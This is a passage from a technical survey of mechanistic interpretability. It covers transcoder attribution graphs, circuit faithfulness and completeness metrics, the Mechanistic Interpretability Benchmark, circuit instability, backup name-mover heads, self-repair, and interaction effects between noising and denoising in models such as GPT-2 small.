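Replacing the MLPs introduces errors that neuron-based methods avoid. When Ameisen and colleagues ran their largest transcoder for the 18-layer model without error terms, its most likely next token matched the original model's on only 50% of test prompts. Error terms remove this mismatch for a given prompt, but they have no incoming edges, so tracing a route backward stops at any error term it reaches. When Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware written in scrambled spelling, almost all nodes on the scrambled words were errors, and the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to those words.

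Cross-layer transcoders can also make an edge look more direct than it is. On "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", ordinary transcoders showed a seven-step chain through features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer version reduced the chain to features in layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but if Copenhagen and Denmark features in the original model reinforce each other from layer to layer, the graph hides this.

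Even without reconstruction errors, the frozen model is only a local description. Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in both the original and the replacement model and compared the resulting changes. One layer later, the changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but they agreed much less after further layers. They suspect that frozen normalisation is one reason the sizes of the changes differed so much. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, including those the prompt has suppressed. To find these, Ameisen and colleagues compared pairs of prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about the invented Michael Batkin.

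Training a transcoder can take so much compute that the method can't be used. Ameisen and colleagues estimate about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a cross-layer transcoder with 2 million features on Gemma-2-2B, and about 3,844 hours for one with 5 million features on the 9-billion-parameter version. Draye and colleagues also made attention sparse in OLMo-7B, but they built attribution graphs only for GPT-2 because training transcoders for the larger model required too much compute.

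## How well high-scoring nodes and edges reproduce the behaviour (from 2024)

Researchers usually check a ranking of nodes or edges by keeping the highest-scoring ones, ablating everything else and measuring how much of the behaviour remains.

### Faithfulness and completeness

Let M be the full model, C a circuit and ∅ the model with every node ablated, and let m( ) be the metric averaged over a dataset. Marks and colleagues define

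faithfulness(C) = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

They ablate a node by setting it to its average activation at that token position, so ∅ still contains information about the task but none about the particular sentence. Completeness applies the same formula to the rest of the model:

completeness(C) = [m(M \ C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M \ C is the model with only the circuit ablated. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. For example, if the metric is 4.0 for the full model, 0.4 with everything ablated and 2.2 for the circuit, faithfulness is 1.8/3.6, or 0.5. If ablating only the circuit leaves 0.76, completeness is 0.36/3.6, or 0.1.

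Faithfulness can exceed 1 when a circuit leaves out heads that make the correct answer less likely. In this example, such a circuit might reach 5.8, a faithfulness of 1.5. Because m is an average, a circuit can have a faithfulness of 1 even if it overshoots on half of the sentences and falls equally short on the others.

These tests are only indirect evidence about the scores. An indirect effect is measured by changing one node in an otherwise clean run, whereas faithfulness depends on many nodes together while the rest are ablated. The two measures can give different results if nodes interact. The tests also use only the order of the scores. If two nodes score 0.9 and 0.3 and both are in the circuit, swapping their scores doesn't change the test result. A faithful circuit of 100 nodes may also include 40 that contribute nothing.

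### Features and neurons in subject-verb agreement

Marks and colleagues tested circuits of SAE features on four kinds of sentence, from "The parents" to "The secretaries near the cars", using pairs that they had not used to find the circuits. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia-70M, and about 500 did in Gemma-2-2B. Circuits of neurons needed around 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to explain half. Ablating a few nodes from the feature circuits eliminated the models' performance, even with all SAE errors left in place. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

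These figures leave out the first third of each circuit. Marks and colleagues excluded it because nodes in early layers mostly respond to specific words, and the test sentences contained different words from the sentences used for discovery. They had also found that gradient estimates were least accurate in early layers, so the test omits the scores that most need checking.

The number of nodes a circuit needs depends heavily on how many layers the test covers. In *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Gemma-1 2B, an 18-layer model, on prompts such as "hot → cold, big → small, fast →". They searched only layers 10 to 17, partly because the estimated effects correlated poorly with exact ones in earlier layers. With zero ablation, 500 nodes gave an average faithfulness of 0.6. Between 10 and 60 nodes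 were enough when they ablated nodes only in layers 11 and 12.

Error nodes make the comparison between features and neurons harder to interpret. Each error node counts as a single node even though it is a whole vector, and no circuit recovers full performance without the residual-stream errors. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, an interim research report, points out that a worse SAE leaves more information in its error, so a circuit that includes the error node needs fewer nodes to reach a given faithfulness, which makes the worse SAE look better by that measure.

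The circuits that Marks and colleagues explained in detail are also much less faithful than those in the headline results. For sentences such as "The girls that the teacher sees", they chose thresholds that made the circuits small enough to annotate, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detect the subject's number, others detect where the clause ends, and others promote the matching verb form. This account is plausible, but each circuit had a faithfulness of 0.21, so it covers about a fifth of the models' performance.

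### A circuit of about 100 neurons

Arora and colleagues repeated the agreement tests on Llama 3.1 8B and found that circuits of MLP neurons could be about as small as circuits of SAE features. They changed what counted as a neuron and how they estimated its effect.

Marks and colleagues used "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation vector, including the output of an MLP layer. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the MLP's nonlinear units, before the layer's last matrix mixes them into its output. The nonlinearity acts on each unit separately, which favours using individual units for individual purposes, whereas each output coordinate combines many units. With integrated gradients as the estimator in both cases, circuits of MLP activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP output coordinates.

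SAE features still gave somewhat smaller circuits than MLP activations when Arora and colleagues used integrated gradients, but not when they used RelP. With RelP, a circuit of about 200 MLP activations was almost perfectly faithful and complete, and according to the paper's abstract, around 100 are needed to control the behaviour. The advantage of activations over output coordinates also held in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B.

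The finding undermines the earlier evidence that neurons are a poor basis for circuits, but the node counts from the two studies can't be compared directly. The studies used different models, and these neuron circuits contain only MLP units, while the feature circuits also contain nodes in attention and the residual stream. A behaviour that depends on 100 MLP neurons may also depend on many attention heads.

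Arora and colleagues also tested high-scoring neurons by changing them directly, which is closer to testing individual scores. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", they found 257 high-scoring neurons and sorted the 23 with meaningful descriptions into six groups. Multiplying a group's activations by a constant changed the model's top answer for every group except the one representing the general idea of a state. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Across 50 such questions, rescaling one neuron could change the answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

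### Deleting features from a classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether the scores were useful for changing a model. In their SHIFT procedure, a person inspects the features with the largest indirect effects on a classifier and deletes those that should be irrelevant to its task.

Marks and colleagues trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifiers could succeed by learning gender instead of profession. The researchers then set to zero the features they judged irrelevant, such as those that promote words associated with women. These made up 55 of the 67 features in the Pythia circuit and 43 of the 46 in the Gemma circuit. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifiers on the same biased data.

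The table shows accuracy on a set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. "Gender" is how often the prediction matches the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups. Each cell gives Pythia first and Gemma second.

| Method | Profession, % | Gender, % | Worst group, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 / 67.7 | 87.4 / 81.9 | 24.4 / 18.2 |
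| Delete random features | 61.8 / 67.3 | 87.5 / 82.3 | 24.4 / 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 / 76.0 | 54.0 / 51.5 | 76.0 / 50.0 |
| SHIFT, then retrain | 93.1 / 95.0 | 52.0 / 52.4 | 89.0 / 92.9 |
| Delete features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 / 80.8 | 54.3 / 53.7 | 62.9 / 56.7 |
| Delete neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 / 65.1 | 73.2 / 84.3 | 41.5 / 5.6 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 / 90.2 | 60.1 / 50.1 | 67.7 / 86.7 |
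| Train on balanced labels | 93.0 / 95.0 | 49.4 / 50.6 | 91.9 / 93.1 |

After retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, even though SHIFT never used balanced labels. The concept bottleneck, which classifies a text only by its similarity to chosen concepts, did better than SHIFT on Gemma before retraining but worse afterwards.

This is good evidence that the highest-scoring features include the ones carrying gender, but weaker evidence about human judgement or the order of the features. People kept only 12 of the 67 Pythia features and 3 of the 46 Gemma features, and the comparison has no baseline that deletes the whole circuit. The automatic choice with balanced labels removed the same number of features from the same circuit, so at least 40 of the 43 Gemma features it removed must be ones that people also removed. Random deletion is also a weak baseline, because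 most SAE features are inactive on any given text.

The poor results for neurons need a similar caveat to the agreement tests. Marks and colleagues could not interpret the neurons and abandoned a version of SHIFT that used them, but they had not restricted their neurons to the kind of MLP activations that Arora and colleagues later found effective.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

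Studies that use different tasks, models and ablations are hard to compare. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) therefore fixes all three for methods that find circuits. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Every input has a fixed patch input, which Mueller and colleagues call the counterfactual.

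The benchmark summarises faithfulness over many circuit sizes. If C_k is a circuit containing at most a fraction k of the model's edges and f is its faithfulness, the two scores are

CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

with k running from 0 to 1. CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards circuits that do the task well, so a higher score is better. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, rewards circuits that behave like the full model, including its mistakes, so 0 is best. Mueller and colleagues separated them because earlier studies had used "faithfulness" for both goals.

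Integrated gradients on the inputs (EAP-IG) has a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04 for IOI in Gemma-2. The same edge scores must have produced different circuits for the two measures, because CPR can't differ from 1 by more than CMD when both are computed on the same circuits. Presumably, the circuits for CPR used the most positive edges, and those for CMD used the edges with the largest absolute scores.

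Both measures also give little weight to small circuits. Mueller and colleagues test sizes from 0.1% to 100% of the edges but calculate the area on a linear scale, so half of it comes from circuits with more than 50% of the edges and a hundredth from circuits with less than 1%. A method that recovers nothing at 50% or below would have a CPR of 0.25 and a CMD of 0.75, the same scores as random edges in GPT-2 small. A circuit small enough for a person to study may therefore be unfaithful even if the method that found it has a low CMD.

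Arora and colleagues added RelP to the benchmark's results for Llama-3.1. The table gives CMD for some of the methods they compared.

| Method | What it scores | IOI | Arithmetic | Multiple choice | ARC, easy | ARC, challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Edges | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Attribution patching | Nodes | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Integrated gradients | Nodes | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
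| Attribution patching | Edges | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | Edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | Edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| RelP | Edges | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Edge circuits match the model's behaviour far more closely than node circuits of the same size. This is partly because Mueller and colleagues count a node as all of its outgoing edges when they measure size, so a node circuit has to include connections that an edge circuit can leave out. On CPR, node circuits sometimes score higher. For multiple choice in Llama-3.1, node circuits found with integrated gradients scored 1.87, while edge circuits found with integrated gradients on inputs scored 1.05.

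Among the edge methods, the more elaborate estimators have no consistent advantage. Arora and colleagues call RelP the best attribution method on the benchmark, but its average CMD of 0.08 equals that of plain attribution patching, and it alone scores best only on the science challenge questions. Mueller and colleagues report that, overall, attribution methods and methods that learn which parts to keep did best at finding circuits.

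The replacement activation matters more than the choice between these estimators. For IOI in GPT-2 small, attribution patching had a CMD of 0.03 with counterfactual activations, 0.29 with average activations and 0.30 with constants chosen to do the least harm. These results come from *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition built on the benchmark. But the final test always used counterfactual activations, so it favoured scores calculated with them.

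The methods rank differently when tested against a known circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to perform IOI using a circuit they had specified, then measured how well each method distinguished that circuit's edges from the rest. On a scale where 1 is perfect, attribution patching scored 0.78 with average activations and 0.73 with counterfactual activations. Integrated gradients scored 0.81 when applied to activations and 0.71 when applied to inputs. Results from one artificial model can't establish which method is best, but they show that the method whose circuit best reproduces a model's behaviour need not be the one that best identifies the edges responsible for it.

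Three teams entered the circuit part of the competition. One averaged the edge scores from several methods, including a learned mask, and raised the CPR for IOI in GPT-2 small to 2.43, from 1.85 with integrated gradients on inputs. Another drew repeated samples from the training data and removed edges whose scores changed sign between samples. It also kept a fixed proportion of positive edges and chose the final circuit with an optimisation program. Arad and colleagues single out this team's CMD scores as especially strong, although most of the gains were about 0.01. For multiple choice in Llama-3.1, its CMD was 0.45, much worse than plain attribution patching's 0.09.

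### Circuits that change with the sample and the settings

Edges whose effects change sign between samples can enter or leave a circuit depending on which sentences a researcher uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured this by drawing four sets of 1,000 examples from about 10,000 and finding a circuit from each. The tasks were agreement, IOI and Greater-Than, in two GPT-2 models and two Pythia models. The study compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Two circuits of 100 edges each, with 60 in common, have an index of 60/140, or 0.43.

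CEAP, an alternative scoring method in the study, produced circuits that were more similar across the four samples than those from EAP-IG, and that reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well. Some of the instability therefore comes from the estimator rather than the model. The study also found that different sentence templates activate distinct circuits, which is a reason to analyse each template separately.

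Instability can occur even with the same dataset. *Certified Circuits* (2026) cites a finding from *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) that EAP-IG circuits can vary substantially between runs. On the image dataset ImageNet, the method introduced in *Certified Circuits* gave circuits with an average overlap of 0.973 across 40 random seeds, and above 0.95 even for the least stable classes. This overlap shows that the procedure is repeatable, but it could still be making the same mistake each time.

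Results also vary with the researcher's choices. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) lists eight, including the objective, the replacement activation, the metric, the circuit size and the prompts. Varying such choices in one model on one task gave an instability of 0.27 for discovered circuits and 0.42 for random circuits of the same size, so the scores carry information. But the circuits' functional behaviour agreed barely more than by chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.015 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two reasonable analyses of the same behaviour could therefore lead to different explanations.

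Two different circuits for the same behaviour can both be correct. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes that several circuits can reproduce a behaviour without error, in which case a faithfulness test cannot choose between them. It also describes research on Pythia models in which individual components changed during training while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

*CIRCUS* (2026) finds circuits under many settings and counts how often each edge appears. It uses these counts to separate a stable core of edges from edges that depend on the settings and from noise. The counts depend on which settings the researcher includes, and the experiments cover only models with 1 to 2 billion parameters on short factual prompts.

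Choosing nodes together can give more faithful circuits than ranking them individually. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trains a mask that switches features on or off so that the circuit's logit difference matches the model's. On code prediction, IOI and agreement tasks, the masks gave more faithful circuits than integrated gradients with the same number of features. On a task of predicting what Python prints for a dictionary key lookup, integrated gradients never recovered more than half of the performance. However, the mask has an advantage because it is trained on nearly the same quantity that the test measures. Integrated gradients also sometimes scored slightly better on completeness.

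The masks were also fairly stable. Across ten settings of the penalty on circuit size, nearly all features in the smaller circuits also appeared in the larger ones. Ranking nodes by their individual scores guarantees this, because lowering the threshold only adds nodes, but separately trained masks could have included different features each time.

### How far edge scores have been tested

Most of the evidence for feature circuits concerns nodes. Kharlapenko and colleagues state in an appendix that, like Marks and colleagues, they do not fully ablate circuit edges. They use edge scores to remove connections from the graph, but their faithfulness test ablates features and leaves every connection between the remaining features intact. Neither faithfulness nor completeness depends on the list of edges, so a random list would give the same results.

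A full test would also have to ablate the edges left out of the circuit. Each feature in the circuit would receive the clean signal along its edges in the circuit and an ablated signal along all others. Two features in the same layer could then require different versions of the same residual stream, so a researcher would have to compute their inputs separately. A circuit with hundreds of features would require hundreds of these calculations for each prompt.

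Kharlapenko and colleagues tested some connections in a more limited way. They found features that detect which task a prompt contains, such as giving antonyms, and later features that help carry it out. Removing the detection features while holding attention patterns fixed substantially reduced the activity of the matching execution features, except in two tasks where the connection was unusually weak. This confirms that the detection features affect the execution features, but it measures the combined effect of all the routes that remain open between them, not the score of a single edge.

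Arora and colleagues come closer in their edge comparison, which ranks connections between neurons, but they too ablate only the neurons.

The evidence is stronger for heads and MLP layers. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark replaces the signal along each omitted edge with its counterfactual value, so the low CMD scores for edge circuits depend on which connections the method chose. But each score is for a large set of edges. Direct comparisons between estimated and exact scores for individual edges, such as those by Syed and colleagues and by Hanna and colleagues, cover only small models.

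## Backup components and interaction effects (2022 to 2026)

A node can contribute heavily to a behaviour and still have an indirect effect close to zero, because other nodes compensate when a researcher patches it. The best-known example is in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit in GPT-2 small.

### Name movers and their backups

Wang and colleagues sorted the 26 attention heads of this circuit into seven groups. Six of the groups have roles that were found through path patching. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", previous token, induction and duplicate token heads detect the repeated "John", and S-inhibition heads reduce the name movers' attention to it. Name movers raise the logit of "Mary", and negative name movers lower it.

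Wang and colleagues found the seventh group while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They replaced the outputs of the three known name movers (heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) with averages over sentences containing three unrelated names. To their surprise, the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%. They then repeated path patching on the altered model, found other heads that now affected the output directly, and called the eight strongest "backup name movers". In the original model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two favoured "John".

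A faithfulness test can't show that a circuit lacks such backups. The full model's logit difference was 3.56. The 26-head circuit fell 0.46 short of that, but a smaller circuit with no backup or negative heads came within 0.1 of it. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed a strict test of completeness, in which removing any subset K of the circuit from both the circuit and the full model should leave the two performing equally well. Marks and colleagues test completeness only for the case where K is the whole circuit.

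Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits and needs only one of them. A circuit containing only the first is perfectly faithful. But if K is that first sub-circuit, removing K leaves this circuit empty, while the full model still works through the second.

A set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. But a search that built K one node at a time to widen the gap found a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is incomplete.

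### Self-repair in a larger model

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and measured two effects of each attention and MLP layer. The direct effect was the amount the layer's own output added to the logit of the model's top answer. To measure what they call the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with values from other prompts and recomputed everything after it. This is the same calculation as a node's indirect effect.

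Removing a layer should also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so the researchers expected total effects to be at least as large as direct effects. For most layers and prompts, total effects were smaller. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more to the answer. The researchers named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top answer, also lowered it less when an attention layer that raised it was removed.

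In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. A layer that directly adds 2 to the logit would then have an indirect effect with a magnitude of only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit on the direct effects explained 92% of the variance in the later layers' response.

McGrath and colleagues distinguish self-repair from erasure, in which a later layer cancels whatever an earlier one writes. If an MLP always subtracts a head's contribution, that contribution never affects the output, so removing the head does not change the output. In self-repair, the contribution does reach the output, and another component supplies a substitute when it is missing. A node's indirect effect can be zero in both cases, so researchers cannot distinguish them by that score alone.

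Wang and colleagues had suspected that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. Chinchilla self-repairs even though it was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair, although it may still contribute in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues suggest that training may occasionally break components and favor models that still work when this happens, but they call this conjecture.

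Some compensation needs no backup component. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to normalisation. Removing a head can shorten the final vector in the residual stream, and dividing by the smaller length makes the remaining contributions larger. Suppose the vector is (8, 6), which has length 10, and m is the first coordinate divided by the length, so m is 0.8. If one head supplied 3.5 of the 8, removing it leaves (4.5, 6), which has length 7.5, and m falls to 0.6. If the length had stayed at 10, m would have fallen to 0.45.

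### Missed causes and broken chains

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that these problems come from the definition of cause behind the measurement, under which an event is a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. Philosophers' standard counterexample is a case of overdetermination, in which Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither throw counts as a cause under this definition.

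Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. Her throw still fails the counterfactual test for causation, because Billy's rock would have broken the bottle a moment later. Philosophers call this preemption, and backup heads are an example of it.

According to Mueller, ablating single components would find the main component in a case of preemption but miss the backup. This holds only if the backup compensates partially. If it compensates fully, ablating the main component has no effect either, and in GPT-2 small, removing all three name movers reduced performance by only 5%. Mueller is more cautious about overdetermination, which nobody had yet demonstrated in a large language model. The effects of components that work in parallel usually add up, so each component still has a measurable effect.

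His other argument is that if one event causes a second and the second causes a third, the first doesn't necessarily cause the third. Suppose a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker, but the boulder did not cause the hiker to survive. The same can happen in a network, as in the earlier example with m = b − 3a, where a affects b and b affects m but a has no effect on m. A circuit diagram with edges from a to b and from b to m therefore doesn't establish that a matters to the output.

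The inference is safe if every path from a to m runs through b and a can produce every value b might take. Mueller takes these conditions from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and thinks neurons, heads and SAE features will rarely meet them. A whole residual-stream vector might meet them, but it is much harder to interpret.

If every node in a circuit must affect the output, the circuit can leave out how the model builds an intermediate result. Marks and colleagues had found a feature in layer 3 of Pythia-70M that helps continue numbered lists, but it had no incoming edges in their circuit. Mueller repeated their method with the feature's activation as the metric. The new graph led from features for particular numbers to features for number sequences, and then to features for increasing sequences.

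To find more of the redundant causes, he recommends both removing components where they are active and inserting them where they are inactive, then keeping any that matter in either test. For pairs of inputs, this means using both noising and denoising.

### Pure effects and interactions

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues turned the disagreement between noising and denoising into a quantity of its own. In their terms, denoising measures the pure indirect effect (PIE) and noising measures the natural indirect effect (NIE). The interaction effect is the difference between them:

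INT = NIE − PIE

A positive INT means the node matters more when the rest of the model runs on the clean input than when it runs on the corrupted one.

Two simple cases show how large the difference can be. Let heads A and B each output 1 on the clean input and 0 on the corrupted input. In the AND model, m is 1 only if both heads output 1. In the OR model, m is 1 if at least one does. The table gives the scores for head A.

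| Quantity | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| m on the clean input | 1 | 1 |
| m on the clean input, A corrupted | 0 | 1 |
| m on the corrupted input, A clean | 0 | 1 |
| m on the corrupted input | 0 | 0 |
| NIE of A (noising) | 1 | 0 |
| PIE of A (denoising) | 0 | 1 |
| INT of A | +1 | −1 |
| xINT of A and B | −1 | +1 |

The last row is a different quantity with a very similar name. The cross-component interaction, xINT, compares noising two nodes together with noising each one alone:

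xINT(A, B) = NIE(A and B together) − NIE(A) − NIE(B)

In the OR model, corrupting either head alone doesn't change m, but corrupting both lowers it by 1, so xINT is +1. Two redundant heads therefore have a negative INT but a positive xINT, so the signs of the two measures have to be interpreted differently.

### The route around every node

In a transformer, the residual stream entering a layer feeds each head, but its information also travels around the head through the skip connection, the layer's other heads and, in a parallel block, the layer's MLP. Noising a head therefore requires two versions of the stream, because the head has to behave as if the stream were corrupted while everything else receives the clean version. Causal researchers call a variable in this position a recanting witness. Pneumonia has the same position in the AZT example of Avin and colleagues.

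A route around the node does not create an interaction unless the later computation is nonlinear. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_B‖ · C

Here δ_M is the change in the node's output between the two inputs, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses it, and C is the greatest curvature of the metric over the range the four runs span. For example, let m = z², where the stream z is 0 on the corrupted input. If the clean node adds 1 and the clean bypass adds 3, m is 1 with the node alone, 9 with the bypass alone and 16 with both. PIE is 1, NIE is 7 and INT is 6, which is the product of the second derivative (2) and the two changes (1 and 3). If m were linear in z, INT would be zero.

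Denoising is less fundamental than the word "pure" suggests. Swapping the labels of the two inputs turns the old NIE into the new PIE with its sign reversed and leaves INT unchanged. Vaidyanathan and colleagues describe noising as a pure effect plus an interaction, but after the swap the same description fits denoising. INT is better understood as the difference between two legitimate scores than as an error in one of them.

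### How far the scores disagree

Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked every attention head in several models by noising and by denoising, using exact patching rather than gradient estimates. The table gives the rank correlation between the two scores in GPT-2 small. A correlation of 1 means that both scores put the heads in the same order.

| Task | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.996 |
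| IOI, with the two names swapped | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | 0.603 |
| Greater-Than | 0.513 |
| IOI, with three unrelated names | 0.509 |

In GPT-2 medium, the correlation for IOI with unrelated names was only 0.15, and in GPT-2 XL the correlation for Greater-Than was 0.10. The researchers attribute the pattern to how similar the two inputs are. An agreement pair differs in a single word, so both changes in the bound are small. But the number of edited words does not reliably predict the correlation, because the corrupted Greater-Than prompt differs only in the last two digits of a year. The bound depends on how far activations move and the curvature.

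Tests on toy models can miss interaction effects. A tool called Tracr compiles short programs into transformers, and researchers test circuit discovery methods on these transformers because the correct circuit is already known. Tracr stores each variable in its own subspace of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it needs, so the contributions of a node and its bypass usually simply add. In 99 of 129 compiled programs, INT was essentially zero for every node and pair of inputs. A method that ignores interactions can therefore do well on these models and still fail on GPT-2.

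### Heads that each ranking misses

Vaidyanathan and colleagues scored all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 IOI pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted sentence. The metric was the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the wrong one. The table shows nine heads from the published circuit, with their ranks in brackets.

| Head | Group | PIE | NIE | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 (1) | 0.294 (12) | −2.281 |
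| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 (2) | −0.473 (142) | −1.558 |
| 10.10 | Backup | 0.481 (4) | 0.113 (20) | −0.368 |
| 9.0 | Backup | 0.076 (12) | −0.024 (128) | −0.100 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 (133) | 1.214 (1) | 1.236 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 (19) | 1.082 (2) | 1.062 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 (63) | 0.544 (5) | 0.544 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 (62) | 0.451 (7) | 0.451 |
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 (144) | −1.249 (144) | 0.365 |

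Head 9.9 has the largest pure effect, but noising it reduces the model's performance only slightly because the rest of the network offsets most of the loss. Head 9.6 copies the correct name, yet corrupting it improves performance, so noising makes it look harmful. Ranking heads by the absolute size of their NIE would return it to ninth place, but its effect would still have the wrong sign. Noising also drops the four backup heads that behave most like name movers from between 4th and 12th place to between 15th and 128th.

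Denoising misses a different part of the circuit. All nine heads that detect the repeated name are in the top 26 by NIE, but only head 5.5 is by PIE. Restoring one of these heads on the corrupted sentence can give later heads the position to avoid, but that sentence contains neither "Mary" nor "John", so the name movers have no "Mary" to copy and the metric hardly changes.

In these data, combining the two tests, as Mueller advises, finds more of the circuit but also adds many more candidates to check. The top 26 heads by NIE include 19 of the circuit's 26 heads, and the top 26 by PIE include 14. Together the two lists include 23, missing only the two negative name movers and backup 11.2, whose scores are negative on both tests. The combined list also includes at least 12 heads from outside the published circuit.

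PIE varied so much between sentences that, for 22 of the 26 circuit heads, its standard deviation across pairs was larger than the absolute value of its mean.

### Removing many heads at once

Most studies choose a set of nodes using their individual scores, but interactions within the set also matter. The effect of noising the whole set is the sum of its members' NIEs plus one xINT term for every combination of two or more members. For 26 heads, there are about 67 million of these extra terms. Rankings of individual heads omit them, but a faithfulness test includes them because it removes all the nodes outside the circuit together.

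In GPT-2 small, corrupting the 26 circuit heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while corrupting all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that corrupting only the circuit heads lowered it more on 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads help the model choose the correct name when the circuit is intact, and corrupting them then lowered the logit difference by 1.44. When the circuit is already corrupted, they push the model towards the wrong name, and corrupting them raised the logit difference by 1.08.

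MLPs can be redundant too, as attention heads can. In the Greater-Than task, ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the metric by 0.374 and ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, which is 0.216 more than the sum of the separate effects. Each MLP partly compensates when the other is ablated, so scoring them separately understates their joint importance.

The cross-interactions also suggest that not every backup head takes over for the name movers. Head 10.2 does, as its NIE rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when all three name movers are corrupted. Head 11.2 switches from harming the task (−0.36) to helping it (0.24). But 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0, three of the four backups that most resemble name movers, have nearly the same NIE whether or not the name movers are corrupted. All three have a negative INT, so a negative INT does not mean that a head will take over.

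### Interactions as evidence

Vaidyanathan and colleagues argue that researchers should measure INT instead of trying to eliminate it. In epidemiology, an interaction can be the main finding. One study of a stomach infection found that drinking alcohol raised the risk for younger people and lowered it for older ones, so an average over both groups would have hidden this difference. In a model, a large INT indicates that a node's effect depends on what the rest of the network is processing, so a ranking by NIE may not hold for other prompts.

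In the IOI circuit, the sign of INT also helps separate groups of heads. All three name movers have a large pure effect and a negative INT. The heads that detect repetition have almost no pure effect and a positive INT, because they matter only if later heads can use their signal. The negative name movers have a negative pure effect and a positive INT, because they do less harm in the clean run.

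The same sign of INT can still have different causes. Induction heads and negative name movers both have a positive INT, but their cross-interactions (xINT) with the S-inhibition heads have opposite signs. xINT is negative for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and a head that detects repetition, as expected of heads in a chain, but positive for all eight pairs of an S-inhibition head and a negative name mover.

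Vaidyanathan and colleagues could interpret these numbers because Wang and colleagues had already worked out what the heads do, partly by removing whole groups of them. INT might help narrow such a search in a less familiar model, but Vaidyanathan and colleagues don't claim it can replace the search. The result also depends on the corrupted input. When the two names are swapped, INT almost disappears, and noising then ranks none of the four induction heads in the top 26.

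Someone who can train part of the model could instead try to remove interactions. In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) train a new output stage whose concepts contribute additively, but this does not explain interactions inside an existing transformer.

### Holding the backups still

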